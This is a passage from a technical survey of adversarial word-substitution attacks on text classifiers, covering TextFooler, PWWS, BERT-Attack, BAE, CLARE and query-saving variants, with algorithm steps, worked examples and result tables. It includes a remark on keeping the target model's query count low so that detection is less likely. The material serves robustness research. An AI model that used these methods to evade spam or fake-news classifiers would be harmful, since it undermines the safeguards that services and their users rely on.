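| BERT, AG's News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

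GAversary did more damage than BAE in every test, but it also changed at least about one and a half times as many words. Unlike the 2018 attack, it has no limit on how far a replacement's meaning may be from the original, and it does not require the same part of speech. The comparison therefore can't show whether the genetic search or the looser rules caused the greater damage. Even with the looser rules, its success rate against BERT on AG's News was only 23%.

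Some of its replacements were reasonable, such as "crying" for "tears" and "ultimate" for "final". But it also replaced "the" with "per" several times, although it is supposed to skip such common words. Both GAversary and BAE also replaced names with others that have similar vectors, such as "Melbourne" with another Australian city. Swapping these names makes a news report false.

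## How does TextFooler replace words one at a time?

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in July 2019, is a greedy attack. It keeps one version of the text and makes the replacement that looks best at each step, without undoing earlier ones, until the label changes. The genetic attack keeps 60 versions and can make about 5,000 queries before it stops. Two other greedy attacks, from 2018 and 2019, use more queries than TextFooler to decide what to replace.

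### Trying every replacement at every step

The most thorough approach is to test every allowed one-word change, make the best one, and repeat. Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), choosing replacements from each word's 15 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. Their attack stops when it has replaced half of the words or when the model gives the wrong label with 70% confidence.

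Two constraints limit the changes. The average of the text's word vectors may move only a short distance, which is meant to preserve the meaning. The probability that a language model assigns to the new text must also be within a factor of about 7.4 of the old text's probability. The researchers dropped the second constraint for spam because many spam messages were already badly written.

On Yelp reviews, the attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%, while choosing at random among the allowed changes lowered it only to 94.5%. However, the attack needs many queries because a review of 152 words, the average for Yelp, has up to 2,280 one-word changes to try, and the attack has to try most of them again after each replacement. TextFooler's whole attack on BERT took an average of 827 queries per Yelp review.

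The attack also worked on naive Bayes, whose accuracy on Yelp fell from 87.9% to 9.0%. Since naive Bayes only adds up word weights, a synonym can change its output only by having a different weight. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "definitely" and "certainly". In a large vocabulary, some pairs like this will occur at different rates in positive and negative reviews by chance, and the model learns the difference. Some replacements were not synonyms. In one review, "the second worst Thai food" became "the second largest Thai food", and "tasteless" became "dorky".

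A later version of the work, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021), replaces the greedy search with a beam search like HotFlip's. It reports less damage. On Yelp, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2% for the LSTM and from 88.0% to 44.5% for naive Bayes. A beam search should usually do at least as well as a greedy one under the same rules, so the later version probably used stricter rules.

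### Weighing the word and its substitute together

An attack can save queries by deciding the order of replacement once, at the start. *Probability weighted word saliency*, or PWWS, does this with a score that covers both the word and its best substitute. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take the substitutes from WordNet. For a word wᵢ in a text x with correct label y, the attack tries every synonym and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. Call that fall ΔPᵢ. The attack also measures the word's saliency, Sᵢ, which is DeepWordBug's replace-1 score under another name: the fall in confidence when an unknown word takes its place. The word's final score is

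Hᵢ = (exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)) · ΔPᵢ.

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack then replaces words in descending order of H until the label changes.

Suppose that only two words in a review matter. Hiding "awful" lowers the model's confidence by 0.40, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers the confidence by only 0.02, because the model also associates the synonyms with negative reviews. Hiding "boring" lowers the confidence by 0.20, and replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by 0.15. PWWS gives the words saliency weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so "awful" scores 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.011 and "boring" scores 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.068. PWWS therefore replaces "boring" first. An attack that ranked words by saliency alone would start with "awful", even though that replacement barely lowers the confidence.

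Saliency affects the order less than the method's name suggests. Two words' saliencies can differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. The values of ΔP can differ by much more (by a factor of 7.5 in this example), so they usually decide the order.

Ren and colleagues compared this order with two simpler ones on IMDB reviews. All three attacks used the best WordNet synonym for each word and differed mainly in which word they replaced first. Before the attacks, the convolutional network was 86.6% accurate and the LSTM was 84.9% accurate.

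| Order of replacement | Convolutional network: accuracy after attack | Words changed | LSTM: accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the words appear in the text | 10.0% | 15.1% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| By saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Going through the review from left to right fooled the models almost as often as PWWS did. A good order mainly reduces the number of words the attack has to change, and on the convolutional network it reduced that number by about three quarters.

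PWWS was much weaker on AG's News, where it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 90.6% to 56.7% while changing 16.8% of the words.

PWWS can also replace a named entity, such as a person or a place, with the entity of the same type that is most common in texts with other labels, which can change the facts in the text. In one negative review, replacing "i gave this movie 1/10" with "i gave this movie 7" was enough to change the model's label from negative (82.8% confidence) to positive (89.8%). The rest of the review is still plainly hostile, but a higher score is real evidence that a review is positive.

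### TextFooler's steps

TextFooler first identifies which words matter, then works through them one at a time, trying replacements only for the current word, whereas PWWS tries every synonym of every word before it changes anything.

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and submits the remaining text. The word's importance is the fall in the model's confidence in the correct label. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves such words up the ranking.
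2. **Remove stop words.** TextFooler never replaces words such as "the" and "when", because doing so tends to ruin the grammar.
3. **Collect candidates.** For the most important remaining word, TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, as long as their cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7.
4. **Check the part of speech.** It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
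5. **Check the sentence.** It puts each remaining candidate into the text and computes the sentence similarity score with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates at or below a set threshold drop out.
6. **Choose.** TextFooler submits the versions that are left. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and returns to step 3 with the next word. If no candidate lowers the confidence, it leaves the word alone.

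In step 6, TextFooler considers the candidates that have passed the checks and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. If any candidates would change the label, it instead picks the one among them that best preserves the meaning, because lowering the confidence further would not help.

For example, a classifier might label the sentence "This film is a dull mess" negative with a confidence of 0.95 (all numbers here are invented). Deleting "dull" lowers the confidence to 0.60, deleting "mess" lowers it to 0.70, and deleting "film" lowers it to 0.94, so their importance scores are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.01. TextFooler skips the stop words "This", "is" and "a" and starts with "dull", which has the highest score.

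Suppose that the neighbours of "dull" are "dullness", "blunt", "boring", "tedious" and "drab". The part-of-speech check removes "dullness", which is a noun. The sentence check removes "blunt", which doesn't fit a sentence about a film. TextFooler submits the other three, and the classifier's confidence in the original label is 0.97 with "boring", 0.88 with "tedious" and 0.62 with "drab". None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "drab", which gives the lowest confidence.

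TextFooler then moves on to "mess". With "drab" already in place, "muddle" lowers the confidence to 0.45 and "shambles" to 0.38, and both change the label. Suppose the sentence similarity score is 0.91 with "muddle" and 0.86 with "shambles". TextFooler picks "muddle" and returns "This film is a drab muddle", which the classifier now labels positive. The attack took 12 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

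TextFooler ranks the words only once. Replacing "dull" might have made "film" more important than "mess", but TextFooler would still have tried "mess" first. Kuleshov and colleagues' attack would have taken the change into account, but it has to try all the possible replacements again after each substitution.

### Differences between the paper and the program

TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, lists several differences between the paper by Jin and colleagues and the program they released. The program requires a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between word vectors, rather than the paper's 0.7, so it can choose looser synonyms. It also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

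The sentence check covers only a 15-word stretch, and it compares each new version with the previous altered version instead of the original. Each change can therefore pass the check while the text as a whole drifts from the original.

A bug in TextFooler's code makes its sentence similarity check stricter. The code converts the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score but doesn't divide the angle by π. At a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would allow angles up to 90 degrees and exclude almost no substitutions. Without the division, the limit is about 29 degrees, or a cosine of 0.88.

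### Results on five datasets

Jin and colleagues attacked three models on 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. Four are the classification datasets described earlier. The fifth, called Fake here, contains news articles labelled real or fake that average 885 words.

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Convolutional network | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
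| MR | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | Convolutional network | 93.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 487 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | Convolutional network | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 228 |
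| AG's News | LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| AG's News | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake | Convolutional network | 96.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% | 3,367 |
| Fake | LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |
| Fake | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On SNLI, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs drawn from speech, fiction and government reports, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6% and from 82.1% to 8.3%.

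BERT stayed more accurate under attack than the older classifiers on all five datasets in the table, and fooling it took more word changes and queries. But the advantage was small: on IMDB, BERT still classified 13.6% of the reviews correctly after the attack, compared with none for the convolutional network. BERT's extra training made it more accurate on ordinary reviews, but most of its vulnerability to the attack remained.

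The perturbation rate on IMDB is low partly because the reviews are long. To fool BERT, TextFooler had to replace about 13 words in each IMDB review, compared with about three in each MR sentence, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that IMDB reviews are easier to attack.

TextFooler was least successful on fake news articles, even though it replaced about 100 words in an average article. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake and much harder to do the reverse, which they call intuitive but don't explain. One possible reason is that a model may treat any of several features, such as loaded words or a sensational headline, as a sign of a fake. An attacker would then need to add only one such sign to make a real article look fake, but remove all of them to make a fake article look real. Similarly, DeepWordBug's misspellings made legitimate Enron emails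 look like spam more easily than they made spam look legitimate.

A person spreading false stories wants the classifier to label them as real, and TextFooler did badly in that direction. The after-attack accuracy averages both directions, so it doesn't measure this threat separately.

### What the ranking and the similarity check contribute

To find out how much the ranking helps, Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace randomly chosen words in BERT's input, keeping the percentage of words replaced and the method of choosing replacements the same. On MR, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% with randomly chosen words and 11.5% with ranked words. The corresponding figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on AG's News, and 59.2% and 4.0% on SNLI.

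This seems to conflict with the finding by Ren and colleagues that left-to-right replacement works almost as well as a good order. But their attack could keep replacing words until the label changed, whereas the random version of TextFooler had a fixed limit on changes. The two experiments suggest that an attacker needs to rank the words if most of the text must stay unchanged, but hardly needs to if any number of words may change.

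Removing the sentence similarity check made the attack stronger. On MR, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 6.2% without the check, compared with 11.5% with it. It also changed a smaller share of the words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and used fewer queries on average (131 instead of 166), but the average similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, with 4.0% of the words changed instead of 6.1%.

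The check therefore stopped few attacks outright, but it steered TextFooler towards less damaging words, so the attack needed more substitutions. In the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. In a description of faces as "very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. "Affective" is the better substitute, but it isn't what the reviewer meant.

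The check made almost no difference on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 4.0% with it and 3.6% without it. Jin and colleagues suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. A simpler explanation may be that the original program skipped the check for most of these sentences. TextAttack's version of the attack skips it for texts shorter than 15 words, and the average SNLI hypothesis has eight.

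### Where the replacements go wrong

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in their altered texts, without saying how common each is. The first is a replacement that fits a different sense of the word. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify to" can replace "show" when evidence shows that something is true, but not when a person shows someone an object. Roth and colleagues point out that an embedding's list of neighbours mixes a word's senses, and TextFooler lacks the language model that the genetic attack uses to filter out replacements that don't fit. Kuleshov and colleagues' attack made the same kind of error in a headline about responsibility for a "shooting", which it changed to "filming".

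The second kind is bad grammar, as when "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, and the part-of-speech check allowed a noun to replace the verb.

The third kind undermines the success rate most, because the sentence can be fluent and the model's answer correct. Suppose the premise is "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis is "a kid is running", so the correct label is entailment. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer establishes whether the hypothesis is true, and the correct label becomes neutral. A model that answers "neutral" is right, but the attack counts as a success. As with the substitutes from HowNet, the same change would rarely affect the correct label of a film review.

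### Doing the same with fewer queries

The ranking step takes one query per word before the attack replaces anything. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tests an attack that first deletes whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then ranks the words inside it. TextBugger had used a similar shortcut in 2018. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the 2025 method reduced the average number of queries per successful attack on IMDB from 425 to 362. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the attack changed 9% of the text instead of 7%. On Yelp reviews, the method reduced the average by only ten queries, from 329.

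An attacker can reduce queries even more by learning beforehand which substitutions tend to work. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, first run a modified TextFooler on many IMDB reviews and record every substitution that helped to change a label. They score each one by how far it lowers the model's confidence, how much it contributes according to a simple linear model of the classifier, and how often it has succeeded, with a penalty for changing the meaning. This produces two dictionaries, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review negative, but the reverse swap doesn't reliably have the opposite effect.

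To attack a new review, the method asks the model for its label, picks the matching dictionary, and applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes or it has tried 30. It then puts back any original words that it can restore without losing the wrong label. The scores also adapt: a substitution that succeeds moves up and one that fails moves down. These are some of the results against BERT on IMDB, where E2A is an earlier attack that learns from separate texts which words are worth replacing:

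| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.4% | 7.4% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 4.1% | 39 |
| Adaptive attack, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27 |
| Same, with a dictionary from a similar model | 99.3% | 5.0% | 30 |

Enhos and colleagues' figure of 107 queries for TextFooler is hard to reconcile with the 1,134 that Jin and colleagues reported. Ranking alone takes one query per word, and an average IMDB review has 215 words, so Enhos and colleagues must have used shorter texts or counted queries differently. Their BERT model was also trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool. The new method used about 30% fewer queries than E2A, which is probably a more reliable measure of what it adds.

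The table also omits the queries used to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues describe choosing 200 common words, taking 100 reviews that contain each one, and attacking every review until they had 100 successes. That comes to two million successful attacks, each needing at least one query. In the same table, the adaptive attack saves about 79 queries per review compared with TextFooler, so it would have to alter some 25,000 reviews to make up for the queries used in preparation.

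The last row matters more to an attacker who worries about detection. In that setup, the preparation queries go to a different model, which could run on the attacker's own computer, and the target receives only 30 queries per review. A service that looks for accounts sending hundreds of near-identical texts would have much less to notice.

The adaptation preserves meaning less well. The reward depends only on whether a substitution changes the label, so words that originally scored low because they altered the meaning can rise in the ranking again. After 2,000 attacks, the average similarity between original and altered reviews had fallen from 0.96 to 0.94. The method has been built only for two-label sentiment classification, where two dictionaries are enough.

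## How does BERT-Attack use a language model to propose replacements?

TextFooler takes a word's substitutes from the same list regardless of the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", it might replace "poor" with "broke", because the two are synonyms when they describe a person's finances. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this example to argue for taking replacements from a model that processes the whole sentence, which could suggest "terrible" instead. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same argument. Both papers appeared in April 2020, and both attacks use BERT to propose replacements.

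The genetic attack of 2018 also used a language model, but only to reject synonyms that didn't fit the context. The model couldn't suggest a word that wasn't on the attack's list of synonyms.

### Predicting a hidden word

BERT gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap in "The restaurant service was ___". "Excellent", "slow" and "terrible" might get high probabilities, and "broke" a very low one. An attacker can use the most probable words as candidate replacements.

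These candidates suit the grammar and the topic, but BERT can't recover the hidden word "poor" from the rest of the sentence, where "excellent" fits as well as "terrible". BERT-Attack tries to solve this by leaving the word visible.

### The steps of BERT-Attack

1. **Rank the words.** BERT-Attack replaces each word in turn with BERT's marker for a hidden word and submits the text. The word's importance is the fall in the target model's logit for the correct label. (A logit is the raw score that a network computes before converting its scores into probabilities.) Only the highest-ranked words are open to change.
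2. **Propose candidates.** It runs BERT once on the original text, with nothing hidden. BERT computes a probability for every token at every position, and the attack keeps the K most probable tokens at each.
3. **Combine fragments.** If BERT's tokeniser splits a word into fragments, the attack lists every combination of the candidates for those fragments. It ranks the combinations by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, and keeps the K best.
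4. **Filter.** It discards stop words. For sentiment tasks, it also discards antonyms of the original word, which it finds with a dictionary.
5. **Replace.** Starting with the most important word, it submits the text with each candidate in place. It stops if the label changes. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the logit most and goes on to the next word.

The BERT-Attack paper leaves out some of the settings. TextAttack quotes them from correspondence with one of the paper's authors: K was 48, and for most datasets the attack could change up to 40% of the words in a text.

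Steps 1 and 5 closely resemble TextFooler, but BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech check and doesn't measure sentence similarity during the search. It stops at the first candidate that changes the label instead of looking for the most similar candidate that would change it. Because BERT runs only once, on the original text, the candidates for later words don't take earlier replacements into account.

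### Why the word stays visible

BERT-Attack doesn't hide a word when it uses BERT to find replacements. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", an example from Li, Ma and colleagues, BERT could just as well suggest "dog". Hiding words would also be slower, since BERT would have to run again for each hidden word.

They took the idea from research on *lexical substitution*, the task of finding words that can replace a given word without changing what the sentence means. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, show that a visible word causes a problem of its own. BERT gives about 99.99% of the probability to the word that is already there, so an attacker has to choose candidates from the remaining 0.01%. For "strong" in a sentence about a wine that is "too strong to drink", the paper lists these suggestions:

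| Treatment of "strong" | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much |
| Hidden | hot, thick, sweet, much |
| Partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard |

Zhou and colleagues partly hide a word by setting a random 30% of the numbers in its vector to zero. BERT-Attack doesn't use this step.

Zhou and colleagues found that BERT suggests acceptable substitutes more often when the original word is visible than when it is hidden. On a standard collection of test sentences, BERT's top 50 suggestions included at least one acceptable substitute in 90.3% of cases when the word was visible, 79.5% when it was hidden and 94.2% when it was partly hidden. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues, 2022) compared several language models and likewise found that substitutes improve when the model has information about the original word.

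But one good word in 50 is a low standard for an attack. With the original word visible, BERT's first suggestion was acceptable only 9.2% of the time. BERT-Attack chooses from its 48 candidates by how much they damage the prediction, so it may well pick a bad one unless a filter removes them.

The antonym filter removes some antonyms, but it catches only pairs listed in the dictionary, and the attack uses it only on sentiment tasks. Antonyms can do just as much harm in sentence-pair tasks, where changing "asleep" to "awake" in a hypothesis can turn the correct label from entailment to contradiction. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

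BERT-Attack's published examples are better than that. The classifier labels a negative review of a television adaptation as positive when "story" changes to "plot". It labels a positive review as negative when "highly recommend" changes to "inordinately recommend", which is odd English but still praise. A third example is more doubtful. The premise "Some rooms have balconies" contradicts "All of the rooms have balconies" only if "some" implies "not all". After the attack changed "some" to "many", the classifier predicted "neutral", but a careful reader might have chosen that label for either version.

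### Results against BERT

Li, Ma and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT models on the same test texts that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler. Before the attacks, BERT's accuracy was 97.8% on the fake news articles, 95.6% on Yelp, 90.9% on IMDB and 94.2% on AG's News.

| Dataset | Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
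| Fake | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Fake | Genetic attack | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | Genetic attack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
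| AG's News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG's News | Genetic attack | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points more than TextFooler did. Its larger advantage was needing fewer changes and queries. In an average fake news article, it replaced about 10 words, compared with about 100 for TextFooler. On IMDB, both attacks used about 216 queries to rank the words, but testing replacements took roughly 240 queries for BERT-Attack and 920 for TextFooler.

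The genetic attack's figures for Fake and IMDB come from only 50 texts each, so their margin of error is about 14 points. The figures, 58.3% and 45.7%, can't be shares of 50 texts, but they match 28 out of 48 and 21 out of 46, so they may cover only the texts that BERT classified correctly before the attack. The genetic attack had also done far better against BERT on IMDB in Zang and colleagues' test, which let it change up to 25% of the words.

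BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler probably comes partly from looser rules. According to the correspondence quoted by TextAttack, Li, Ma and colleagues applied their similarity threshold only after the search, at between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. TextFooler checks every candidate during the search. Without that check, TextFooler left BERT with 11.2% accuracy on IMDB and changed 4.0% of the words, almost exactly matching BERT-Attack. But the looser rules didn't lower the average similarity score for whole IMDB reviews, which was 0.86 for both attacks.

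BERT-Attack was less effective on very short texts. On SNLI hypotheses, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.0%. On the longer premises, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy more than TextFooler did, to 16.1% compared with 20.8%. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that a very short sentence gives BERT too little context to propose sensible words, and that attackers could combine their method with synonym lists.

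### Other targets and running time

The target doesn't have to be BERT. The same attack worked on LSTMs and on BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT:

| Dataset | Target | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | BERT-large | 98.2% | 12.4% | 2.9% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Yelp | BERT-large | 97.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
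| MultiNLI | ESIM | 76.2% | 9.6% | 21.7% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-large | 86.4% | 13.2% | 7.4% |

ESIM, an LSTM-based model for sentence pairs, was no more accurate after the attack than BERT-large, but the attack had to change about three times as many words to fool it. Against the LSTM on IMDB, BERT-Attack was weaker than TextFooler, which left that model with 0.3% accuracy but changed nearly twice as many words.

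Li, Ma and colleagues report that BERT-Attack took an average of 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 seconds for TextFooler and 2,582 seconds (43 minutes) for the genetic attack. But TextAttack's documentation describes its own version of BERT-Attack as "super slow". The number of fragment combinations is a likely reason. With K = 48, a word split into two fragments has 2,304 combinations and a word split into three has 110,592, and each combination needs a perplexity score. In the original test, handling fragments added only 1.8 seconds per review, which suggests that the researchers' program didn't score every combination.

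TextAttack now sets K to 8 by default to keep the running time manageable, while OpenAttack, another library of attacks, uses 36. The results that two papers report for "BERT-Attack" may therefore come from noticeably different attacks. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the success rate rises with K.

### What the parts of BERT-Attack contribute

Without the fragment step, BERT-Attack has to skip any word that the tokeniser splits. Skipping these words raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MultiNLI premises. The step therefore makes the attack slightly stronger, but it takes a lot of computation if the program scores every combination.

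The order of replacement matters more. These are the results on MultiNLI, where BERT started at 85.1%:

| Order | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The attack succeeded on 68% of the sentence pairs that BERT had classified correctly, even when it started with the least important words. The proposed replacements must be quite damaging for the attack to succeed so often when it targets words in such a poor order.

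BERT-Attack also tested dropping candidates that BERT gave a low probability. On IMDB, this reduced the number of queries only from 454 to 440 and raised after-attack accuracy by one point.

### BAE: inserting words as well

BAE resembles TextFooler more than BERT-Attack does. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by deleting them, checks each candidate's part of speech, and requires a sentence similarity score of at least 0.8. But it hides the word before BERT generates 50 candidates, so it relies on the similarity score and an antonym filter to reject suggestions such as "bad" for "good".

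BAE's main addition is inserting words: it can put a mask token to the left or right of an important word and let BERT fill it. BAE has four versions: one only replaces words, one only inserts them, one chooses between the two at each position, and one replaces a word and then inserts another beside it. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack on four sets of short texts. MPQA contains positive and negative phrases, Subj contains subjective and objective sentences, and TREC contains questions of six types.

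| Dataset | Original accuracy | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

BAE with replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler on three of the four datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT don't change a BERT classifier's internal vectors much, because the two models started from the same parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT classifiers and did slightly better than TextFooler on most datasets. BAE's stricter rules during the search may matter more.

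On MR, 24.3% of the test sentences withstood replacement alone but not the version of the attack that can either replace or insert words. The insertion attack changed the positive sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT labelled negative. The correct label is certainly still positive, since "lovely" and "pleasant" add praise, although "film platform" is nonsense.

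Garg and Ramakrishnan also tested BAE on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, but they used only 100 short sentences from each, averaging between 10 and 18 words, so their results aren't comparable with BERT-Attack's results on full reviews. Later comparisons may also underrate BAE, because TextAttack includes only the replacement version, which is the weakest of BAE's four versions against BERT.

### CLARE: choosing the edit before the position

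*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2020) introduced CLARE, which can replace a word, insert one anywhere in the text, or merge two neighbouring words into one, for example by turning "cybersecurity chief" into "chief". It merges only noun phrases. For each edit, CLARE hides the relevant words and gets candidates from a small version of RoBERTa. A candidate must have a high enough probability in context and keep the sentence similarity score above a threshold.

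BERT-Attack and BAE first rank words by importance and then look for substitutes. CLARE instead finds the best candidate for every possible edit at every position and measures how much each one lowers the classifier's confidence. It then applies the edits in order, starting with the largest drop, and makes at most one edit per position. PWWS had taken a similar approach with synonyms.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 texts of up to 100 words from each dataset. They also tested a version of TextFooler that uses GPT-2 to reject synonyms that don't fit the context. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and the original texts averaged 51.5 on Yelp and 62.8 on AG's News.

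| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 0.70 |
| Yelp | TextFooler with GPT-2 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.72 |
| Yelp | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.78 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 0.69 |
| AG's News | TextFooler with GPT-2 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 0.74 |
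| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| AG's News | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |

The rows for TextFooler with GPT-2 are the best evidence for using a language model to propose words instead of only to check them. Filtering TextFooler's synonyms with GPT-2 made the Yelp texts about as fluent as BERT-Attack's, but it cut the success rate by more than half, presumably because too few synonyms were left. BERT-Attack succeeded on 71.8% of texts.

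The success rates depend on the settings. The figures Li, Ma and colleagues report for BERT-Attack imply success rates of 94.7% on Yelp and 88.7% on AG's News, well above those in the table.

On AG's News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts using replacements, insertions and merges together, 66.7% with replacements alone, 68.1% with insertions alone and 47.2% with merges alone. Removing the requirement that words be probable under RoBERTa raised the success rate to 95.7%, but nearly doubled the perplexity and lowered the similarity score to 0.61. Using BERT instead of RoBERTa to propose words hardly changed the success rate (78.4%) but increased the share of words changed from 6.1% to 8.3%.

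Fluent edits can still change the facts. On AG's News, 64% of CLARE's replacements were of nouns, and its candidates for "cybersecurity" in a story about the US government's cybersecurity chief included "surveillance" and "intelligence". In another example, the premise was that a woman tried a spell, "but nothing happened", and the hypothesis was that she became frustrated when it didn't work. CLARE changed the premise to "nothing unexpected happened", and the model's label changed from neutral to contradiction. The new premise could mean that the spell worked as planned, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer.

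### Combining context with a synonym list

*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) shows BERT the original word in another way. Its attack gives BERT two sentences, the original and a copy with the word hidden, such as "I love this movie" followed by "I ___ this movie". Given only the second sentence, BERT might suggest "hate", but the first lets it use "love" as a clue while still suggesting other words. BERT can handle such pairs because its training included judging whether one sentence followed another. *LSBert* (2020) had already used the same arrangement to replace difficult words with simpler ones.

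The attack then applies a synonym check, discarding any of BERT's 50 candidates whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. It also checks sentence similarity during the search, as TextFooler does. These are the results against BERT:

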